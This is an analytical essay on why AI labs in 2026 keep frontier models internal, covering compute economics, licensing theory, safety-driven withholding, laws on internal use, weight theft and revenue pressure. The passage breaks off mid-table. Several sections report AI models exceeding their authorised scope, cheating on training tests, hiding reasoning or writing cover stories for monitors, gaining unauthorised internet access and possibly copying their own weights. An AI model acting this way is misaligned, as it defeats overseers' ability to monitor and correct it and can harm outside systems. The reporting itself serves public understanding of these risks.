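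The example assumes that a lab always has more research to run on its chips. An episode at OpenAI in August suggests this is realistic. New security restrictions required researchers to run the Astra model in more secure environments, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those models made up for about 85% of the drop.

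If internal use is becoming more valuable, the share of compute that goes to customers should fall. Anthropic's share seems to have fallen in the year to mid-2026, but that could also be because it learned to serve each customer with fewer chips. The example also implies that customers should pay more for each unit of compute, about 17 instead of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their token prices by a fifth in November, which seems to be evidence against this, unless they were also getting more tokens from each chip.

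A lab could also use a private head start for safety. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, and a lab that believed this might give its safety staff the model some months before anyone else. In one week of July, according to Mint, safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not measure the whole effort.

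### Keeping the model to build products

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology, July 2026), the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz makes a commercial case for withholding that doesn't rely on AI research. He argues that a lab's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. A lab with a long lead should sell access at a high markup, because customers can't get anything comparable elsewhere. When several labs are level, competition drives down the price of access, and a lab does better by selling products built on its models.

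Kantrowitz thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhere in between, with a relatively narrow lead over a field that might include five, six or seven labs. He suggested that such a lab might do best to "pull up the ladder" by keeping its best model and using it to build products that competitors could not match with older models. Anthropic already had Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT into an application that included its programming agent, Codex. Both labs could go on to compete with the software companies that bought access to their models.

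He admitted that this would be very controversial and would probably destroy the labs' API revenue as they prepared to go public. Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview that same week. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing," he said, adding that he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands. That is easy for a chief executive to say, but OpenAI has acted consistently with it so far, selling GPT-6.2 Astra to developers and most paying ChatGPT users in November.

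Some versions of this strategy still give customers access to the model. If a lab closed its API but offered its best model in a chat application, subscribers could still give the model their own tasks and complain about the results. Customers lose access when they get only what the model has made, such as an accounting program it wrote, or a service in which it does work they can't see.

### Licensing compared with own use

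Economists have long studied whether an inventor should use an invention or license it to others. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), worked out what an inventor can earn by licensing a cheaper process to a competitive industry. Suppose many firms together make a million units a year, each costing $10 to make and selling for $10, and a new process cuts the cost to $7. The inventor can license the process to all of them for $3 a unit. Each unit still costs the firms $10, including the fee, and they still charge $10, while the inventor collects $3 million a year.

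If the inventor keeps the process and takes over the market by charging just under $10, it also earns about $3 million. An inventor that can charge its customers the full value of its invention has no reason to compete with them.

A narrow lead does not by itself give a lab a reason to prefer products to licensing, which is a problem for Kantrowitz's argument. Suppose a rival lab sells, almost for free, a model that cuts the firms' cost to $8 a unit. The firms will now pay at most $1 a unit for the better model, so the lab's licensing income falls to $1 million. If the lab enters the industry itself, its competitors can sell at $8, so it also makes only $1 a unit. The narrow lead reduces both incomes equally, and larger sales at the lower price would raise both equally.

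The most plausible other reason to favour products is that their customers stay. A developer who uses a model through an API can often switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, whereas a company that has moved its files, habits and staff training to a new application may stay for years. A lab with a four-month lead can charge extra for access for four months, but a product that wins customers in those months could keep earning money after the lead has gone. Incumbent software firms have the same advantage, however, and four months may not be enough to win over their customers. Kantrowitz thinks it might be, because many incumbents are held back by old products and organisations that are slow to change.

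Labs also can't charge every customer what the model is worth to them. They set one price per token, so a firm that makes $10,000 from an answer pays the same as a student who uses a similar one for homework. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The results suggest that the benefit to users, beyond what they pay, is much larger than the companies' revenue. A lab can't collect most of that benefit by withholding the model, because the benefit comes from people using the chatbot themselves. But where a few businesses make very large profits from a model, the lab may earn more by using it to do the same work itself.

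Financial trading is the clearest case, because a trading strategy loses value as more people use it. Suppose a model finds a pricing error that one firm can exploit for $10 million a year. If a second firm learns of it, their competing trades shrink the error and the two might make $6 million between them, while ten firms might make almost nothing. Nobody will pay much for a strategy that everyone else can buy, so whoever discovers it does best to keep it secret.

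Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, reserves its Medallion fund for its own staff. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money. It still offers outsiders other funds, which have earned far less. A lab that kept its best model and sold a weaker one would be doing something very similar.

Trading is probably too small a business to replace selling models, though. Medallion, one of the most successful funds ever, made a little over $100 billion in trading profits from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. A lab could trade with its best model and also sell the model for other purposes, but customers would then trade with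 it too. The lab could forbid this, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a request to analyse a company's accounts looks much the same whether it comes from a trader or an auditor.

### What labs would need besides the model

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often lose out to companies that come later. An invention earns money only in combination with what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff, repair services and customers' trust. If competitors can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns those assets. One of his examples is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, and General Electric, which already sold them medical equipment, was better placed to provide both. EMI left the business around the end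 of the decade.

An AI lab's lead also erodes easily, since open models follow the best closed ones within months. Teece advises inventors in this position to control any scarce and essential assets, if they can afford them. Labs have done this in programming, where they were their own first customers and could sell directly to developers. Companies that owned large products before they had large models are in an even better position, because they can profit from a model without finding new customers. Stix and colleagues mention that Meta used TestGen-LLM, its system for writing software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook applications. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok, his company's model, to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees.

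The main objection to keeping a model for a lab's own products is that the lab lacks the expertise to build products for most industries. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers in almost every line of business. To replace that revenue with their own products, they would have to understand insurance claims, hospital billing, ship design and many other fields, and find buyers in each. Selling access to the model leaves that work to companies that already know their businesses.

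In terms of Arrow's example, a lab that is new to an industry might cut the cost of a unit only to $9, while an experienced firm with the same model could cut it to $7. The lab would then make $1 million by entering the industry and $3 million by licensing. Entering would make as much money as licensing only if the lab lost two thirds of the licence income through copying or a poor bargain.

A very capable model might supply much of the missing expertise. If it could do the work of an experienced claims manager, the lab would not need to hire one. But an insurance company also needs a licence, capital, years of customer data, and a reputation that customers have reason to trust. The lab could buy an insurance company, but that would take money and management time that it could have spent on AI. It could also give one insurer exclusive use of the model in return for a share of the profits.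 This limited release would let the lab use the insurer's assets while keeping the model from the rest of the industry.

A short lead also rules out businesses that take a long time to build. A lab that is four months ahead can write and launch software before competitors have an equally good model, but it can't build a hospital chain or run a clinical trial in that time. Patents could be an exception. If a model can identify promising drug compounds, the lab could file patents first and sell the rights to pharmaceutical companies, which would run the trials. Its advantage would then last long after rivals had caught up, although it would need enough laboratory evidence to support the patents.

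The objection is much weaker when the lab uses its model for AI research. The lab already employs specialists in the field and owns the code, data and chips. It can also put the results into its next model within months and sell that model, or a smaller one distilled from it, to its existing customers.

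## Danger, security and rules that apply at release

In 2026, the reason labs gave most often for withholding a model was danger. They rarely say that they are doing it to save chips or to keep the model's help for themselves. Some of the danger comes from customers, who could use a capable model to break into computers or design a weapon, and a lab can prevent that by not selling the model. But a model can also do damage that nobody asked for, such as by attacking a computer system to finish a task. This can happen while only the lab's own staff are using the model, so keeping it off the market doesn't remove that danger.

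### Four models that labs held back

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it exploited them without human help. The same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It charged for the model but committed up to $100 million in credits to cover partners' use.

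Anthropic's staff started using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Signs from training had worried the company, so it first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to make sure the model wouldn't damage its systems. It had never done such a review before internal use. The review didn't catch everything. Anthropic reports that early internal versions took problematic actions, and that it found problems in its safety processes after staff had used the model.

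No rule forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Anthropic also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even under general release. The main worry was cyberattacks, which the company's later risk report did not include among its core threats. Zvi Mowshowitz finds that omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, published on thezvi.

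Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason for not releasing Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, according to the company, it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and Model 2 was one of them. Staff were using the model heavily for programming, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August in a risk report, in which the company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the decision not to release Model 2 to worries about misalignment and cybersecurity.

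Model 2 was only slightly ahead on general tests. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index it led by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. This resembles the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which gives a lab a commercial reason to keep a model to itself whether or not it is dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal tasks, but he also thinks the company may have considered it too dangerous to release or feared that it would speed up rivals.

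In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the version of the framework published in April 2025, a model at the next level down, "High", needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never sells it. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

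A lab can also change its own rules. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, because most of it dated from when the dangers were still theoretical. Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its lab will move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

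GPT-6.1 Astra presented a different problem, because it reportedly strayed outside its authorised scope in internal tests. The scope is what the user has permitted, such as which files the model may change and which computers it may contact. A model that exceeds it might be asked to fix one program and then alter the settings of another. Filters that block dangerous requests don't help, because the request itself is harmless. OpenAI therefore couldn't solve the problem by reserving one set of abilities for trusted users, as it had with GPT-6 Astra. It could train the model further or limit what the model can reach, which would also make it less useful. It isn't clear from the press account how often the model overstepped or how much damage it could have done. OpenAI's researchers would face the same problem if they used the model, and they can give their agents access to code and chips that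 customers can't reach.

### What employees told Axios

By November some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release any of their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that unreleased models were far more powerful than those on sale and that internal tests had shown them to be difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Mills also reports that the Anthropic mathematician who presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had used an unreleased research version of Claude. If so, the proof is evidence of a gap between internal and public models after all.

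The sources gave technical reasons for their fear. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for passing tests. If cheating earns a higher score than honest work, training strengthens whatever led the model to cheat. More capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Labs have relied on reading a model's intermediate reasoning to catch cheating, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A lab that can't trust the reasoning has to judge the model by its actions alone, and it may see a harmful action only after it happens.

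Staff and other researchers were debating several options, including using frontier models only internally and no longer training new ones. Some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders their benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get the results of a model's work but have much less direct control over the model. The researchers warned that internal testing and use carry risks too, according to Business Today.

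OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply shows whether the employees are right about the models.

The article also gives no measurements, such as test scores or failure rates, that could settle the question. Mills reports what more than two dozen sources said, which can't show how common their view is in companies with thousands of staff. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. But the sources may have seen results that no outsider has, and so many separate accounts are harder to dismiss than one resignation letter.

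Even formal assessments have little outside evidence behind them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had saturated most of the relevant tests. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, for much the same reason. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz writes that it had not done so.

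The best public support for the employees' fears comes from incidents the companies have admitted. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. The OpenAI models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face were also unreleased. These events establish that internal models can harm outsiders, but not that a well-monitored model in ordinary use would do so.

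### Danger as marketing or cover

When a lab warns that a model is too dangerous to sell, it also tells investors and customers that the model is very powerful. Sceptics made this point about GPT-2 in 2019, and The Blaze recalled that episode as a standard for judging Anthropic's claims after the Mythos Preview announcement. OpenAI found little sign of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2, which gives some reason for doubt, but claims about software flaws are easier to check than predictions of mass propaganda. Engineers who repair a flaw that Mythos Preview found can see whether it was real and how serious it was. Willison, a software developer with no access to the model, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

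Both companies were preparing to sell shares in 2026, which gave them an unusually strong reason to impress investors. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, said, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He claimed that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Another researcher, Marks, said that more senior employees were more concerned (Fortune, 2026). He thought the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

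The stock market offers weaker evidence. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning Mills's article came out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If investors were reacting to the article, talk of danger is poor advertising. But the drop may have had other causes, such as the previous day's news about Nvidia.

Sincere fear among the staff doesn't show why a company withheld a model. Executives could agree that it is dangerous and still hold it back mainly because they are short of chips or want to stop rivals from copying it. Danger sounds better than a chip shortage, so a company with several reasons will probably mention danger first. The company's actions with the model are better evidence of its motives.

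A lab that fears its model will act on its own should restrict its staff's use of the model too. If it doesn't, heavy internal use suggests that the lab doesn't believe its own warning, or that it values the model's help more than it fears the model. But a lab that fears only misuse by customers can consistently allow unrestricted internal use, because it trusts its employees more than strangers. Heavy internal use of Mythos Preview would therefore be little evidence that Anthropic doubted its own warning, since it withheld the model mainly because attackers might use it.

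Giving up revenue is the most costly way for a lab to show that it is withholding a model because of danger. A lab that gives up sales it could easily have made is more believable than one whose model was expensive to serve or about to become obsolete. Releasing the model, or one like it, once safeguards exist also makes the lab more believable, because a lab that only wanted exclusive use would have no reason to build safeguards for customers.

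| Model | Limits on the lab's own use | What the lab gave up | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24-hour review, then widespread use | General sales, though it set a price for partners | Anthropic sold similar models with safeguards |
| Model 2 | No special limits known; heavy use | Probably little, since customers could buy models nearly as good on general tests | No release planned as of August |
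| GPT-6 Astra | More secure environments, and fewer experiments as a result | Several weeks of sales | General release, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | An October launch | OpenAI skipped it and sold GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

GPT-6 Astra fits the danger explanation best. OpenAI's security restrictions disrupted its own researchers' work with the model, which a company is unlikely to accept for publicity. OpenAI sold the model within weeks, so it evidently didn't want to keep the whole model to itself.

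The record for Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale, and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. By 1 September it was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model. This matches Anthropic's stated plan. But Fable 5.1 also cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview. If the price reflects the cost of serving the model, a wide release became much cheaper over the same months in which the safeguards improved, and either change could explain the release.

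### What the law requires for internal use

Laws also affect whether a lab releases a model, because they impose different duties for selling a model than for using it. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules in the European Union and the United States as they stood in January 2026.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, and both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when it gave partners access but has never deployed Model 2. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

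Large developers still have duties for models they use only internally. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of the risks every three months. They must also report serious incidents and state whether internal use was involved.

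California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who work on such risks and report their concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. New York has no such protection, but it requires large developers to register every two years.

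The EU AI Act is less direct. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, while its rules for AI systems also apply when a provider puts a system into service for its own use. According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use in the EU, because a lab has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before its staff can work with it.

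A lab could dispute that conclusion, because the same recital exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. The lab could argue that an assistant for its researchers qualifies, but a regulator could answer that the assistant is helping to build the next model for sale. The Act separately exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that this exemption covers safety experiments and not commercial model development, but they describe the key boundaries as untested.

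Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for complying with its rules on general-purpose models must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even incidents involving a model they never release. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which the code defines as a high-level description.

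### Three gaps in the rules

The first gap Kwon and Casper identify is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a lab could give a model to a few hundred researchers for months and still claim to be testing it. A federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 does even less to regulate internal use. It requires developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the ban that enforces this requirement applies only when a developer lets a model leave its custody.

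The rules are also written as if a model stays the same between assessments. Customers want stable versions, which gives a lab natural points at which to test, but its own staff may be happy with a model that changes every day. Suppose a lab assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on its private code and connecting it to other agents. Each change is small, and the lab decides which changes are large enough to disclose. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody tested in January, yet the regulator may hear nothing until the next quarterly summary.

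The third gap is in what regulators can find out, because an internal model leaves none of the public traces of a product on sale. The federal bill would let the government demand a developer's code and weights, but officials would have to know which developer to ask. New York's register lists developers but not their internal models. Regulators receive the quarterly summaries automatically, but neither state requires developers to submit the test data behind them or provides an independent way to check them.

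A deadline of 15 days or 72 hours does no good while the developer doesn't know that anything has happened. The earliest of Anthropic's own incidents happened in April, and the company did not notice it for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. According to Mowshowitz, the tests had given models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In one case Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

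### Why duties tied to release favour internal use

A law can leave internal use completely legal and still push models towards it. In the earlier example, a lab with C units of compute gains 20√C − F by releasing a model, where F is the fixed cost of release. Let D be the cost of a legal duty that applies only on release, such as detailed testing and a public report. Then

gain from release = 20√C − F − D

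If the duty also applied to internal use, the lab would pay D whether or not it released the model, so D would not affect the comparison. The table assumes a fixed cost of 50 and a duty that costs 120.

| Rule | Gain from release with 25 units | Gain from release with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 50 | 150 |
| Duty on release only | −70 | 30 |
| Same duty on release and internal use | 50 | 150 |

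The smaller lab keeps the model for itself if the duty applies only to release, but it is better off selling if the duty also covers internal use, because it then pays the 120 either way. It would not give up the model to avoid the 120, because internal use alone is worth 400 to it.

The legal duties on release and internal use won't cancel out exactly. Preparing a model for millions of strangers takes more testing than preparing it for employees, so release will usually remain more expensive under any sensible law. A law that treats both alike can also favour internal use, because a lab that does too little testing on an internal model may never be found out, while one that does so on a public model may have to answer to customers and reporters. The duty on internal use is then less of a burden in practice than the law's text suggests.

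A legislator may want a lab to keep a model internal. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals, a rule that makes release expensive protects the hospitals. Such a rule works badly when the danger comes from the model itself, because internal models often run with weaker safeguards than released ones. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A release-only rule treats both dangers the same way. Mythos Preview is an example of the first danger, and GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the second.

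### Stealing the weights

Withholding a model stops competitors from training on its answers, but they can still try to steal its weights. A lab can't take back stolen weights the way it can close a suspicious customer's account. The thief needs enough chips to run the model but none of the compute used to train it. The model's safeguards may also not survive the theft. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview for testing, and anyone who stole that version could use it without those safeguards.

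Keeping a model internal leaves fewer places from which someone could steal it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, and each additional service adds machines and staff that Anthropic has to trust. A purely internal model can stay on fewer machines with fewer outside connections.

Limiting how fast data leaves those machines can also help. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second. A lab could impose such a limit on an internal model fairly easily, because text takes up little space and few people outside the building need the model's answers. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

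However, withholding makes theft more attractive. A foreign government can buy access to a model on sale through a front company, as the distillation campaigns suggest, but it can get a withheld model's abilities only by stealing the model. Kwon and Casper expect internal models to become high-value targets for this reason, particularly for states. They list protections such as computers with no internet connection, hardware that prevents the weights from being copied, monitoring of insiders and checks on suppliers' software. These cost money and slow researchers down, so a lab that hopes to gain a lead by using its model quickly will be tempted to skip some of them.

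A capable model might also copy its own weights to a computer that the lab doesn't control. Anthropic lists this danger in its risk report and argues that it would detect the attempt and limit the damage. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model, and he sees no reason to assume that the harm would be small if Model 2 escaped. Anthropic appears to have accepted some delay for security, since its spokesperson told Mills that it had postponed pretraining a recent model to allow for more protection.

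## How revenue, investors and rivals push labs to release

Anthropic also mentions delayed training in its prospectus. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company put off training a powerful model over security concerns while racing to meet demand for Claude. Financial pressure came up in 10 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues as a reason to expect labs to release research-capable models, as often as limited compute came up as a reason to expect them not to. "Holding a model back is expensive," said one participant, a start-up founder, who thought labs had to raise another $20 billion every year and needed growing revenue to show investors.

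Anthropic raised about $200 billion in 2026. A profile of the company by the research firm Sacra lists funding rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $105 billion more.

### Revenue and promised spending

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts, so Anthropic's finances are now much clearer than OpenAI's. The table combines figures from Sacra and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The run rate is roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve.

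| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, same months | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue run rate, 31 October | $81 billion |
| Future revenue already under contract, 30 September | $13.8 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September | $146.6 billion |
| Spending commitments due within a year of 30 September | $69.8 billion |
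| All spending commitments, some lasting until 2045 | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than its customers have promised to pay. Its contracted revenue is less than one quarter's sales. Most customers pay for what they use, and many can stop at short notice. Anthropic has less freedom with its suppliers. It can cancel a lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

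Anthropic can meet these bills without releasing any particular model next month. Its cash and credit, plus the proceeds of the listing, come to about $250 billion, which would cover more than three years of commitments at next year's level. But about $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, so it needs roughly another $200 billion by then. That is about two and a half years of revenue at October's rate, before it pays salaries or orders more chips. The company can afford to delay a release by some months, but it has to keep selling competitive models to pay the rest.

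Investors can react to slower growth before a lab's bills come due. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 45%, which, according to TechCentral.ie, helped lower the valuation investors expected from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic still added more than $5 billion of revenue in the slower quarter. It sold its shares at $83, above its planned range, and they closed 17% higher on 19 November, their first day of trading.

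Other shareholders can't force a release by vote, because the founders keep 50.1% of the voting power. Investors' influence comes from the price they will pay for new shares, which matters a great deal to a company with these commitments and also matters to its staff, many of whom own shares.

OpenAI remains private, but it was raising money at the same time. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money, and hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. The release of its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, was part of its case to investors. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI said growth had sped up after the launch, annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and it projected $70 billion by the end of the year.

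Investors may also accept some internal use. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its staff's use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had exceeded its monthly personnel costs since April. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless Claude does much of the work of building the next Claude. Shareholders who believe this might accept Anthropic keeping a model internal for a while, provided that the next one sells.

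### How much revenue depends on the newest model

TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. That share of third-quarter revenue would be about $13.6 billion. A lab that stopped releasing new models would seem to put most of its income at risk within half a year.

That share is a poor measure of what withholding the strongest model would cost. It covers every recent model, including cheaper ones that many customers use for everyday work. It also counts people who would have kept paying for the older model if the newer one had never appeared. Suppose a quarter of a lab's revenue comes from its strongest model, and 60% of those customers would settle for the next one down at the same price. Withholding the strongest model would then cost the lab 10% of its revenue. If rivals sell something better in the meantime,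 more customers will leave, and some of them will move their everyday work to the rival too.

Anthropic's results suggest that withholding a model can cost a lab little revenue. The company kept Mythos Preview off general sale from April until June 2026, and its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it also released two new Opus models in those months. In the third quarter the public could buy a Mythos-class model for at least part of the time, yet growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period of weaker quality compared with rivals, when users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some observers also blame the summer season.

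Growth seems to have recovered once Anthropic had a popular model again. It launched Opus 5.5 in September. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites analyst Henry Blodget's estimate that revenue grew by only 4% that month. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion, or about 14%. One good month doesn't prove that the model caused the recovery, since businesses also return from summer holidays. But both quarters fit the idea that revenue depends much more on how a lab's ordinary models compare with rivals' models than on whether its best one is available.

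### How quickly a lead runs out

A lab can charge extra for a model only while nobody else sells an equal one. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If a lab finishes a model seven weeks ahead of its rivals and holds it back for four, it can charge the premium for only three weeks, and a delay of two months would use up the whole lead.

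The price of any given level of performance also keeps falling. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026. That is a factor of 34 in about 22 months, so the price halved roughly every 4.3 months. If the decline stayed steady, then

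price after t months = starting price × 2^(−t/4.3)

A model that could sell for $50 per million tokens today would sell for about $36 after two months and $19 after six. The loss would be smaller than the price drop, because the model also gets cheaper to serve, and the premium on the hardest tasks may last longer than Morningstar's average implies. Sales also grow as prices drop. A Morningstar analyst quoted by TechCentral.ie thinks even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace.

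A lab that withholds its strongest model can't safely rely on selling an older one, because open-weight models are only months behind. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers there evidently pay well for models they think are better and very little for the rest, so a lab that fell a few months behind would be competing with models that anyone can download.

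Analysts disagree about how quickly customers would leave a lab that withheld its best model. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* argues that benchmark leads fade within 6 to 12 months but switching costs don't. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems that test and publish their software, and they won't rebuild those systems for a slightly better rival model. Sacra says many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a maker of legal software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Both accounts can be right, since a firm may keep its tools and still send a growing share of its work to another lab. A lab that withholds its best model for a few weeks probably loses new business first and established customers later.

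### Two labs choosing at the same time

Pressure from rivals can remain even when every lab would be better off without it. Suppose two equal labs each have a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it. The hypothetical numbers below show each lab's profit over the months in which the model is current, with lab A's profit first in each cell and lab B's second.

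| | B releases | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
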